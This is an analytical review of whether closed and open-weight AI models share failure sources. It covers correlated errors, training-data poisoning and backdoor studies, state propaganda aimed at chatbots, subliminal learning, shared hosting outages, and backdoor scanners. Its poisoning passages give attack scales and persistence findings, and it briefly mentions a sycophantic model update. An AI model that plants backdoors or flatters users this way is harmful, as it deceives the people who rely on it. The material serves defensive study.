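None of these studies directly compares how closed and open-weight models fail. The nearest evidence is in the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. The Hugging Face models are open-weight, while HELM includes many closed ones alongside open models such as Llama. Raw agreement on wrong answers is higher on HELM, but so is chance agreement. One way to allow for this is to divide the excess over chance by the largest possible excess, which gives

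(0.60 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.40 for HELM and (0.42 − 0.13)/(1 − 0.13) ≈ 0.34 for Hugging Face.

The remaining gap is small, and the two leaderboards also differ in their questions and in their models' accuracy, so the comparison is weak evidence for any effect of how the models were released.

The programming results also show no clear divide between open and closed models. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, the open-weight GPT-OSS and the closed Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least similar failures of any pair. The closed Claude 3 Haiku and the open-weight DeepSeek-Coder-v2, both weaker models, were among the pairs with the most similar failures. A firm that pairs a closed model with an open one can therefore get either an unusually good backup or an unusually poor one.

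Attacks also transfer more easily between similar models. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found this in tests of 20 open-weight models. A fair test of closed against open models would give the same open-ended questions to models of similar accuracy, and compare closed pairs, open pairs and mixed pairs. Chen's 67 models include both kinds, so the data for a first attempt may already exist.

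## Can corrupted web text reach closed and open models alike?

Two developers that share no weights can still train on the same web pages. Each chooses its pages before deciding whether to sell access to the model or publish its weights, so corrupted text can affect both closed and open models.

### How developers build a pretraining corpus

Most developers start with Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that a non-profit of the same name collects and gives away. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the archive holds more than 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month. Nearly half of the pages added each month are usually in English. The crawler cannot reach pages that require a login, so the archive lacks much of social media.

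A developer extracts the text from these pages, sorts it by language, deletes duplicates and filters out spam and poor writing, often with a small AI model that scores each page. The developer then adds other sources, such as Wikipedia, public code, books, scientific papers and text licensed from publishers.

Common Crawl probably contains more than 100 trillion tokens, and a training set typically has between 200 billion and 20 trillion. If two developers each drew 20 trillion tokens at random from 100 trillion, they would share a fifth of their text. At 1 trillion each, they would share 1%. But developers filter for similar qualities instead of choosing at random, so they probably agree most on clean, informative pages, and nearly all of them add Wikipedia. Some start from an already cleaned corpus, such as FineWeb, which Hugging Face made from Common Crawl. Two developers who both start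 from FineWeb have almost the same web text.

We don't know how much training data closed and open models share because most developers keep their data secret, including many that publish their weights. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) wanted to compare models' writing with the human writing the models were trained on, but they had to guess which datasets had been used, even for Llama 2, whose weights anyone can download.

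### Shared data and shared mistakes

Shared text would matter less if models trained on it made different mistakes. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether they do. For two models that fail a share p₁ and a share p₂ of people, their measure is

H = (share of people whom both models fail)/(p₁p₂).

H is 1 when the failures are independent. If two models each fail 20% of people, independent failures would lead both to fail the same 4% of people. If both fail the same 6% instead, H is 1.5 and the error correlation is 0.125.

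In one test, three models used US census records to predict whether a person had a job, health insurance and an income above a certain level. The team trained all three on the same people's records, or trained each on records of different people from the same population. A second test did the same with 1,000 German credit contracts. Accuracy was almost the same with shared and separate records, but models with shared records usually failed more of the same people. There were exceptions, partly because few people are failed by every model, which makes H unstable.

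Sharing a foundation model had a less clear effect. The team trained models to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, some from scratch and others starting from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on a much larger set of images and captions. The models trained from scratch failed on the same photographs more often than those built on CLIP. The team suggests that the models trained from scratch had learned quirks of the celebrity dataset, while CLIP's broader training protected the others. If so, this is another effect of shared data. In a test with the language model RoBERTa, failures were most alike when the team left the base model's weights unchanged and trained only a final layer. But a method that changed less than 0.1% of the weights produced failures no more alike than one that changed all of them.

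The experiments used simple models, and the shared and separate records came from the same population. The results therefore support the direction of the effect but give little evidence of its size for large language models with overlapping web corpora.

Web text can also have a shared effect on models without any attacker. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that the discussion of AI systems in a model's training text changes how the finished model behaves. The effect survived both the training that turns a model into an assistant and further fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and Python code. Every developer that uses recent web pages trains on much the same discussion of AI.

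### Can outsiders tamper with the text?

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that outsiders could alter part of the data developers train on. They examined ten datasets, three of faces and seven of images with captions. Each was a list of web addresses, and the content at an address can change after the list's maintainers have checked it. For $60, the team could have controlled 0.01% of either of two datasets, or about 40,000 images in the smaller one. For $1,000, it could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten. The team knew of no real attack of this kind. Six of the datasets later added integrity checks, which detect whether a downloaded file differs from the original.

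Tampering of this kind may not reach developers who downloaded the files before the change. Common Crawl and Wikipedia, however, publish copies of the text itself, so everyone who uses the same copy gets any malicious text that was on a page when the copy was made. Carlini and colleagues warned Wikipedia that its copies could preserve a malicious edit even after volunteers had reversed it. An integrity check cannot detect such an edit, because it only confirms that everyone has the same file.

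In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much planted text it takes to change a model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and placed 100, 250 or 500 documents in each corpus to make the model produce gibberish after a particular phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the tokens. Researchers had previously thought of the amount needed as a percentage of the corpus, which would make large models hard to attack.

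The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the planted behaviour was to comply with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B and, through OpenAI's API, the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. In both, the number of planted examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to Llama. This compares an open and a closed model directly, but it covers only one of each, and the planted text was in the fine-tuning data, not the pretraining corpus.

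The pretraining result has important limits. Today's largest training sets may have 20 trillion tokens, 77 times as many as the largest in the experiment, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough at that size. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to learn. Souly and colleagues did not test whether this behaviour would survive the later training that a real assistant goes through. In a related experiment, continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a planted behaviour.

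Hu and colleagues help to fill this gap. Their models kept a harmful behaviour through later training on clean data. In their main experiments, planted text made up 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens. That is about 100 million tokens, or 238 times the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But their largest model still misbehaved in some tests when the share was only 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to Souly and colleagues' total. The planted text did not depend on the model's design or the developer's later training, so the same text could affect several developers' models, unlike an attack tailored to one developer. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes earlier work on OLMo, a fully open model family, in which four kinds of planted behaviour often survived later training. One survived when the planted text was only 0.001% of the corpus.

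### Propaganda written for AI models

In February 2024 VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed a network of more than 190 websites, also known as Pravda, that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model designed to treat languages more equally. Investigators think its operators mainly want to influence AI models rather than human readers, a tactic they call "LLM grooming". Another Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency, planned about 200,000 web pages for Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms, according to leaked documents that Bloomberg obtained and Главком's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* summarised. The documents are good evidence of intent, but they don't establish that any model changed.

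Researchers disagree about whether the tactic works. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated false claims from the Pravda network in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in a Harvard Kennedy School journal, found little evidence of grooming. It tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 prompts from Manchester and Bern. According to UTS (2025), 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to websites linked to the Kremlin. If each chatbot answered each prompt once in each city, 5% is about five of 104 answers. The results may differ partly because NewsGuard asked about false claims that the network was already spreading.

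According to the Harvard study, the references to Kremlin-linked sites result from data voids, which are subjects with little credible information online. If only propaganda sites discuss an invented scandal, a chatbot that searches the web for it will find propaganda. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, accepts that data voids explain some failures but argues that others result from deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems. The two explanations are compatible, since someone can fill a data void on purpose.

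Most of the audits cannot separate what a model learned in training from what it found through web search. A chatbot that cites a page has usually just retrieved it, so the citation is weak evidence of what is in the weights. The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models in 2026 and found that about one in six supported or amplified claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation, while 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Demos emphasised false material on credible-looking sites that chatbots find through search. A journalist at the German broadcaster NDR analysed the Pravda network's German site, which has published more than 800,000 articles since June 2023. Chatbots cited the network in only 2 of NDR's 30 test queries, according to Volný's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. Asking the same questions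 with web search switched off would better test whether the propaganda has entered the weights.

Corrupted text in search results and corrupted text in a model's training data are different common causes of correlated failure. An operator can immediately block a website from search, whether the application uses an open or closed model. Text that has influenced the weights may keep its effect until the developer retrains the model, and people running downloaded copies would have to replace those copies.

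Volný's article also treats the finding that 250 documents were enough as evidence that 250 articles could put a piece of information into any model. Souly and colleagues tested whether a model would learn a particular response to a rare phrase, not whether it would learn a false claim about a subject that other pages discuss. Even if Common Crawl had collected all 3.6 million Pravda articles in 2024, they would have been at most about 0.01% of the 36 to 60 billion pages it adds in a year. Their share would be much larger among pages on an obscure subject or in a language with few websites, where a false claim is most likely to go unchallenged.

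### Training on other models' answers

Developers also train models on text that other models have written. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's output, and either model can be closed or open. Vicuna, for example, is an open model made by fine-tuning Llama on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. The developer of a closed model may also train on answers from open models, or collect them from the web without knowing their source. Few developers disclose enough for outsiders to measure how common this is.

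A student model can copy its teacher's mistakes, and it can also acquire traits that do not appear in the teacher's text. Cloud and colleagues reported this second effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. As Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, the researchers told a teacher model to love cats, had it continue lists of random numbers, removed everything except the numbers, and fine-tuned a student on them. The student became more likely to name cats as its favorite animal. The effect appeared in OpenAI's closed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B.

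Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely required the teacher and student to share a base model. Their mathematical explanation is that when both models start from the same weights, training the student to match the teacher's output on any subject tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's moved. If the starting weights differ, the same change in output can come from a different change in weights. This condition would confine the effect to models derived from one base, such as two fine-tunes of the same Qwen model.

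Later experiments mostly support the condition, but not as an absolute rule:

| Source | Trait | Student with the same base | Student with a different base |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) | Preference for cats, passed on through numbers | 57% to 80% of answers named cats | A few per cent, compared with none before training |
| *Beyond Owls* (2026) | Skill at counting letters, passed on through answers to everyday instructions | Accuracy rose by 16.8 percentage points | 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control |
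| Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* | Preference for an animal, passed on through numbers | 97% of students had a stronger preference than every control | 14% between two model families |

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also tested whether three animal preferences transferred between OLMo and Qwen, in both directions, and concluded that none did. But Tang and colleagues found weak transfer between models that had different starting weights, training text, sizes or designs. Among the students that beat every control, the median rise in the preference was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model and 2.5 points when they came from different families. The main models Tang and colleagues used had only 160 million weights, which is very small by current standards.

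Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA, and that it depended heavily on the instructions accompanying each question. In one test, a preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the instructions matched those used in training, but only to about 13% when the team removed them. Tang and colleagues, however, observed the effect with full fine-tuning in their small models. Both results may be right for the models tested. Subliminal learning is therefore an unreliable way to pass on a trait, but a developer who filters the training text could easily miss it.

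Number lists are also a poor guide to ordinary distillation, which uses sentences. According to Tang and colleagues, two other teams have reported that preferences can pass between model families through ordinary prose, even after filtering. Prose can carry an opinion in its choice of words and examples, so the student may not need the same starting weights as the teacher. A shared base model therefore seems to matter less for the kind of text that developers use most.

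Common training methods can also make open and closed models behave alike. Wu and colleagues asked models to review 742 books. Human readers' average opinion of a book ranged from very negative to very positive, whereas the models' reviews were overwhelmingly positive. The open Llama 2 and Vicuna models and OpenAI's closed models narrowed the range of opinion to a similar degree. Changing the prompt or the randomness of the answers did not fix this. Wu and colleagues attribute it mainly to the later training that makes a model agreeable to users, so a more varied corpus might not fix it either.

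### What could make the corpora fail separately?

Differences between training corpora help only if they affect whether a harmful text gets in. A crawl date keeps out text published after it, but older text can still be in every corpus, and the developer's next model will probably include the newer text. Two developers with different crawl dates may therefore have the same flaw at different times, so the later one may be able to learn from the earlier one's problem if someone notices it.

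Using different filters can make it much rarer for all models to have the same flaw, but more likely that at least one does. Suppose planted text gets through any one filter, and causes a flaw, in 20% of cases. If four developers use the same filter, all four models have the flaw in 20% of cases and none has it in the other 80%. If their filters work independently, all four models have the flaw in only 0.16% of cases, but at least one has it in 59%. The average number of flawed models is 0.8 either way.

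Each filter would also have to be thorough. If 1,000 planted documents reached a corpus, removing three quarters of them would leave 250, which was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A filter would have to remove 90% to leave 100, which was too few. TildeOpen's developers removed whole websites, including the Pravda network and others sanctioned under EU law. They knew of no earlier model whose developers had filtered out state propaganda this way. Blocking a site is simple and thorough, but someone has to identify it first.

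Training on other languages reduces overlap with English corpora, but most developers of general-purpose models include English because it has so much text. The Pravda network also publishes in dozens of languages, and a small language may have too few credible pages to contradict a false one.

Licensed text can be easier to trust, since a publisher has usually edited it and a developer can check where it came from. But the experiments suggest that adding more of it would not dilute corrupted web text, because the effect of planted documents depended on their number and little on the amount of clean text. Developers would instead have to replace web pages with licensed text, which would leave them with far less data. Developers that license the same archives would also share any faults in them.

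### What does a published corpus add?

When the training data is secret, an open-weight model is little better than a closed one for tracing the source of odd behaviour. A firm can test the open model privately as often as it likes and inspect its internal workings. But it usually cannot tell whether the behaviour came from a web page, a licensed book or another model's answers, or whether the same source affected a competitor's model.

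The Allen Institute for AI publishes OLMo's training text along with its weights, so if someone discovers a planted phrase, anyone can search the text for it and count how often it occurs. Researchers can also run controlled experiments. Tang and colleagues compared OLMo models that differed in their starting weights or training text. They found that a preference passed between models with different starting weights in 48% of cases when the models shared training text and in 37% when they did not. Outside researchers could not run that comparison on models whose developers keep their training text secret.

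Publishing a corpus doesn't prevent tampering. People inspecting it have to know what to search for, and harmful text may look ordinary. Attackers can read the corpus too, and the attacks that Carlini and colleagues described relied on published lists of web addresses to find targets. Other developers may reuse a published corpus because it is free and well prepared, and any flaw in it then spreads to their models.

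A published corpus can also help developers of models not trained on it. Much of its text comes from the same web pages that closed developers use, so if someone finds a planted document in OLMo's corpus, closed developers have reason to search their own.

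## Which hosting services and software do closed and open models share?

Closed and open models also share much of the equipment and software that runs them. Both need chips, a data centre, a network connection and a program that runs the weights. The developer of a closed model chooses these for its customers or leaves some of these choices to a cloud partner. A firm that uses an open-weight model makes its own choices, but it may choose the same suppliers.

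### Chips and data centres

Most closed and open models run on Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs). If Nvidia stopped selling them, those already installed would keep working, so a shared chip maker is more likely to cause a shortage than an outage. A fault in the software written for one type of chip can cause harm much sooner.

Anthropic runs Claude on three types of chip: Nvidia GPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs. According to InfoQ (2025), two of the three faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025 arose on TPU servers. One was a wrong setting, and the other was a hidden bug in the compiler, which translates a model's calculations into instructions for the chip. Using several types of chip limited how many requests each fault reached, but it also made the faults harder to find, because users' symptoms varied with the chips that handled their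 requests and their reports did not point to a single cause.

Competing AI companies can also share a data centre. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a Tennessee data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. SpaceX owns the site, and its AI business, SpaceXAI, makes the competing Grok models. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor as the users of a second, larger site in Memphis. Cursor's Composer 2 derives from the open-weight Kimi K2.5. A fault at the Memphis site could therefore affect both closed models and a derivative of an open one, unless Cursor uses the site only for training.

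The owner can also take capacity back. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, reserved the right to reclaim the computing power if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) assumed that Musk would decide what counts as harm and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Cloud companies group their data centres into regions, and a fault can disable much of a region at once. This happened to Amazon's Northern Virginia region on the night of 19 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to the DNS records for DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services use. DNS translates a service's name into a network address.

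Amazon had several copies of a program that kept these records up to date. One copy fell behind and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy, which was deleting outdated sets, then deleted the set now in use. This left the directory with no address for DynamoDB. The programs could not repair the record, so engineers repaired it by hand. Amazon restored the database in about three hours, but the resulting problems in other services lasted until the next afternoon, 14 and a half hours after the outage began.

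TechSpot's *Massive AWS outage takes down dozens of services* (2025) reports that Perplexity, an AI search service, went down and that its chief executive blamed Amazon. Tom's Guide (2025) reports that a problem with OpenAI's login system affected access to ChatGPT and the API. A login failure can therefore lock users out of a model that is working normally.

Firms that ran open-weight models on Amazon's servers did better, provided that they kept those servers running. AWS reports that servers already running stayed healthy throughout, but attempts to start new ones failed for about eight hours, until 10:36 am Pacific time. A firm that switched its servers off overnight to save money might not have been able to restart them until early afternoon, New York time. Some firms also lost connections to healthy servers because Amazon's load balancers, which distribute requests among servers, repeatedly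 removed them after false alarms.

### Network services

Many websites route their traffic through a network company that filters out attacks and speeds up delivery. Cloudflare, one of the largest, had a worldwide outage on 18 November 2025. OpenAI (2025) says that a faulty configuration at an unnamed outside networking provider caused errors on OpenAI's websites for about three hours that morning. ChatGPT's phone apps and OpenAI's API kept working. Applications built on OpenAI's models could therefore still get answers, but customers could not reach applications whose own websites depended on Cloudflare. The same would have been true of applications built on open-weight models.

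A longer network failure in July 2026 did reach the API. According to OpenAI (2026), an infrastructure provider ran routine maintenance on more devices than it intended, which removed routes that carried traffic in and out of one region. As service began to recover, the provider's automatic protection against floods of malicious traffic dropped legitimate traffic in other regions. ChatGPT, the API and the coding tool Codex had intermittent errors for nearly seven hours.

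Firms can also buy access to many models through a gateway such as OpenRouter, which is meant to send requests to another provider when one fails. OpenRouter failed on 17 and 19 February 2026 because of a fault at the company that supplied its cache, a fast temporary store of data. OpenRouter (2026) acknowledges that some customers received an error code that normally indicates a problem with their own credentials. Fallback software may not switch to a backup after such an error, because changing providers would not normally fix a credentials problem. Customers of closed and open models were equally exposed, because both used the same gateway.

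### What happened on 3 September 2026?

On 3 September 2026 Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had trouble within a few hours, which led to reports of a shared failure. The providers' own records confirm three outages:

| Service | Start and end (UTC) | Provider's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 to 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 to about 17:07 | An outage at SpaceXAI's Memphis data centre |
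| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:58 to 16:55 | A "routing error" |

OpenAI's status entry gives no times, so the table uses those in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's updates. In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, Ticong (2026) calculated that all three services had problems at once for 93 minutes, assuming that OpenAI's began at 14:43. With the later start in the table, the overlap is 78 minutes. Not every user necessarily lost all three services during that time, since Anthropic and OpenAI reported higher error rates, not total shutdowns.

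Some reports listed Google's Gemini as a fourth service that failed, but Google recorded no incident that day, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. Notebookcheck reports that Downdetector, a website that collects user complaints, received about 500 complaints about Gemini, compared with a peak of more than 35,000 about ChatGPT in the United States. The Gemini complaints could easily have come from people having trouble with another service.

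Claude and Grok probably failed for the same reason. Their problems began within minutes of each other, Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceXAI's owner, and SpaceXAI apologised to unnamed "compute partners" for the Memphis outage, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Coincidence is unlikely, because if each service had ten outages every 90 days at random times, an outage of one would start within seven minutes of an outage of the other in only about one 90-day period in a hundred. But Anthropic has not named an outside supplier, so the link remains an inference.

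ChatGPT's trouble began more than an hour later. According to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*, some users on X suggested that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok had overloaded it. The order of events fits this theory, but Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, found no verified evidence for it. OpenAI's explanation also doesn't depend on extra users. In a separate incident, OpenAI accidentally sent too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of its capacity, and the site failed for about 40 minutes. Such an error could overload some servers on an ordinary day, though displaced users might have made it worse.

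Outages at OpenAI and Anthropic could also overlap by chance. Notebookcheck puts the downtime over 90 days at roughly eight hours for ChatGPT and 13 for Claude. If each ChatGPT outage lasted two hours and each Claude outage three, and they happened at random times, at least two would overlap in about 4% of 90-day periods, or once in six years. The chance is higher in practice because companies make more changes, and have more users, during the working day.

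Duke University's *AI* (2026), a notice to staff and students, reported that OpenAI's services were failing and then added that Claude was having problems too. Whatever the cause, anyone there who switched from one to the other may have found both unreliable. An open-weight model would have kept working if it ran on the university's own computers or at a cloud company that did not depend on Memphis or the faulty part of OpenAI's systems.

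### Inference software

Inference software loads a model's weights and uses them to answer requests. Developers of closed models rarely publish theirs. Firms that host open-weight models tend to use one of a few free programs, such as vLLM or SGLang. A security flaw in one of these programs affects every host that runs it, whichever model the host offers.

Different programs can also have the same flaw. In November 2025 the security company Oligo Security reported that developers had copied unsafe code between several programs, including Meta's Llama Stack, vLLM, SGLang and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. The code accepted data over a network and unpacked it with pickle, a Python tool that can run commands hidden in the data. An attacker who could reach the right network port could have taken control of the server. Keeping the port closed to outsiders made a firm much safer. A firm that ran two of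 these programs as a precaution could still have had the flaw in both.

Copied code is harder to notice than a shared cloud company. A firm can ask its hosts where their servers are, but few hosts could list every project their software copied code from. Closed developers may use some of the same code, and their customers have no way to check.

### Hugging Face as a single source

Once a firm has downloaded a model's weights from Hugging Face, an outage there does not stop its application. But many hosts set up each new server to fetch the weights when it starts, so they need the site whenever they add or replace a machine.

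Hugging Face depends on cloud companies. Some downloads from its Singapore region once failed over about three hours, but other regions were unaffected. IsDown, which collects companies' status notices, lists that region under Amazon's cloud. IsDown's *Outage in Hugging Face* (2025) also records about three hours of degraded service on 20 October 2025, during Amazon's outage, but gives no cause. Hugging Face's own archive (2025) lists no incidents for that month, so the evidence of a connection is weak. If Hugging Face and Amazon did fail together, a host on Amazon's cloud could not have started a new server there and might also have had trouble downloading the weights to start one elsewhere.

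Security is a greater concern than downtime. Hugging Face suffered a break-in in July 2026. For people who download models, the worst result of any such break-in would be altered weights, because everyone who downloaded the file afterwards would get the altered version, though earlier copies would be safe. A firm can detect a change by comparing a new download's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, with one it recorded earlier. A hash published on the same site is less reliable because an intruder who can replace the file may be able to replace the hash too.

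Nvidia makes the chips that most open-weight models run on, and buying Hugging Face would also give it the main source of those models. Nvidia has good reason to keep downloads easy, because people who run models need chips, but it would have less reason to help models run well on competitors' chips. After the purchase, a decision by Nvidia, or a government order to it, could affect both the chips and the supply of models. If the US government ordered Hugging Face to remove a model, new downloads would stop there, but existing copies would keep working and other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, could still offer it. By contrast, the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models left customers with no copy to fall back on.

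### Do open weights spread the hosting risk?

Supporters of open weights point out that many companies can host the same model, so the failure of one need not stop an application. Whether this helps depends on what the hosts share. Suppose a shared cloud region is down for a share c of the time, and each host also fails independently for a share a of the remaining time. With k hosts in that region, the share of time when none of them works is

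c + (1 − c)aᵏ.

This has the same form as the formula for questions that every model gets wrong, so adding hosts does not change c. Suppose the region has one 14.5-hour outage a year, the length of Amazon's, and each host's own faults affect it 0.5% of the time, which is between Notebookcheck's figures for ChatGPT and Claude.

| Arrangement | Time a year with no working host |
|---|---|
| One host | 58 hours |
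| Two hosts in the same cloud region | 15 hours |
| Three hosts in the same cloud region | 14.5 hours |
| Two hosts in regions that fail independently | about 25 minutes |

A second host greatly reduces downtime even in the same region, but a third there adds almost no benefit. Moving one of two hosts to an independent region helps far more than adding a third. The table probably overstates downtime within one region because it assumes that a regional outage stops every host, whereas servers that were already running stayed up during Amazon's outage.

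Amazon had an estimated 30% of the world's cloud market in mid-2025, according to Engadget's *Amazon's AWS outage on October 20 knocked services like Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite* (2025). If two hosts chose their clouds independently, in proportion to market share, both would choose Amazon about 9% of the time. The true overlap is probably higher, because hosts of large models need many advanced chips in one place and so have fewer clouds to choose from. The largest open models also have only a handful of hosts.

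Some closed models also have more than one host. Customers can buy Claude from Anthropic or through Amazon's cloud, and most of those who bought it through the cloud avoided the faults of August 2025. But they can choose only among the hosts that Anthropic allows. A firm using an open-weight model can choose hosts with different clouds, network companies and inference software, or run the model on its own premises. It gets little benefit from this choice if it picks hosts by price without checking what they have in common.

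## Who can find and repair a shared flaw, and how fast?

A firm can run an open-weight model on unrelated hosts and still have the same flaw on all of them, because every host loads the same weights. Someone then has to notice the flaw, find its cause, fix it and get the fix to every application.

### Repairing a closed model

The developer of a closed model can go back to an earlier version, add a filter or train the model further. Customers get the fix as soon as it reaches the servers, except that those who have pinned an older version get it only if it is a filter.

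Noticing the problem usually takes longer than installing the fix. OpenAI took about four days to undo its sycophantic GPT-4o update, and only one of those days was spent restoring the old version. Anthropic took weeks to trace its three serving faults of August 2025. Its filter against the Fable 5 jailbreak went live 19 days after the government's order, though the company also had to satisfy the government before it could bring the model back. These cases may not be typical, since they include only faults that someone noticed and the companies disclosed.

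Going back to an earlier version helps only if that version lacked the flaw. If the flaw came from poisoned web text, every version trained on that text may have it. A filter can block a known trigger or harmful answer, but the flaw stays in the model's weights.

Outsiders have little way to confirm a repair. They can rerun the prompts that used to go wrong, which is a fair test for a wrong answer or a known jailbreak but a poor one for a backdoor whose trigger they don't know. The developer is best placed to find the cause because it can examine both the weights and the training data, but customers depend on it to look and to report what it finds. For example, the success rate Anthropic gives for its new Fable 5 filter is the company's own figure.

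### Searching open weights for backdoors

Anyone can study an open-weight model for as long as they like, but much of that study doesn't require the weights. For example, ordinary testing, which also works through an API, revealed the weak safeguards and insecure code reported in DeepSeek's models. Access to the weights should help most with finding backdoors, which ordinary testing tends to miss.

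*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft built to find hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off in a model. It needs only the model's files, so the user does not have to know the trigger or the behaviour, or have a trusted original for comparison.

The scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the behaviour. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and records how the model continues under 510 different settings. A backdoored model often writes out poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then places each string that recurs in this output in front of ordinary prompts. If the string is a real trigger, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and the model's answers become less varied and very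 different from its usual ones. Recovering part of the trigger is often enough. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time.

According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026), Microsoft's scanner detected backdoors in 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed response to a trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also recovered working triggers for most of the models that wrote insecure code. The scanner works best on fixed responses, may miss other kinds of backdoor and cannot scan a model available only through an API, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). Microsoft's researchers planted the backdoors themselves, in models with at most 14 billion weights.

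The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 models, but its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, at the 95% confidence level. This matters because backdoors are probably rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 models have one. The scanner would find about nine of them, but even with a 1% false-alarm rate it would also flag about 100 clean models, so only about one flagged model in twelve would have a backdoor.

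Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested another scanner on 22 models used during its development. The scanner labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious".

| Scanner | Needs a trusted original? | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed responses only | No | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
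| Tanveer, counting only "backdoored" | No, but it can use one | 4 of 5 | 0 of 17 |
| Tanveer, also counting "suspicious" | No, but it can use one | 5 of 5 | 17 of 17 |

Tampering is much easier to detect with a trusted original to compare against. Tanveer altered about 0.0002% of the weights of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered copy always ranked the same next token first as the original, but comparing the two sets of weights showed a clear anomaly. Such a comparison can reveal tampering by someone who re-uploads a popular model, but if the flaw is in the developer's own release, and so shared by all derivatives, there is no clean original to compare against.

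Other tests have had weaker results. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor. The check used a single sampling setting, so it was not a full test of the scanner. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for what triggers a known hidden behaviour, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Boisvert and colleagues tried four guardrail models, which check an AI system's inputs and actions for signs of harm, and one method that examines weights. None stopped the planted data leak.

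### From detection to repair

Bullwinkel and colleagues consider removing backdoors by retraining expensive and impractical at scale, because the retraining often has to be adjusted separately for each model. AI News concludes that the main option after a scan finds a backdoor is to discard the model.

A more precise repair would change only the part of the model that causes the flaw. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that made two models, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, switch from English to French or German. Some internal features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not control the behaviour, while switching off other features suppressed it. A repair therefore has to target the features that produce the behaviour, which may not be the ones that detect the trigger.

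If someone produces a clean version of a popular base model, a firm that uses the base unchanged can download the new weights and run its usual tests. A firm that fine-tuned the old base has to repeat that training on the new one, so it needs its old dataset, someone who knows how the model was made, and money for the computing. Some people who uploaded fine-tuned models will no longer have any of these.

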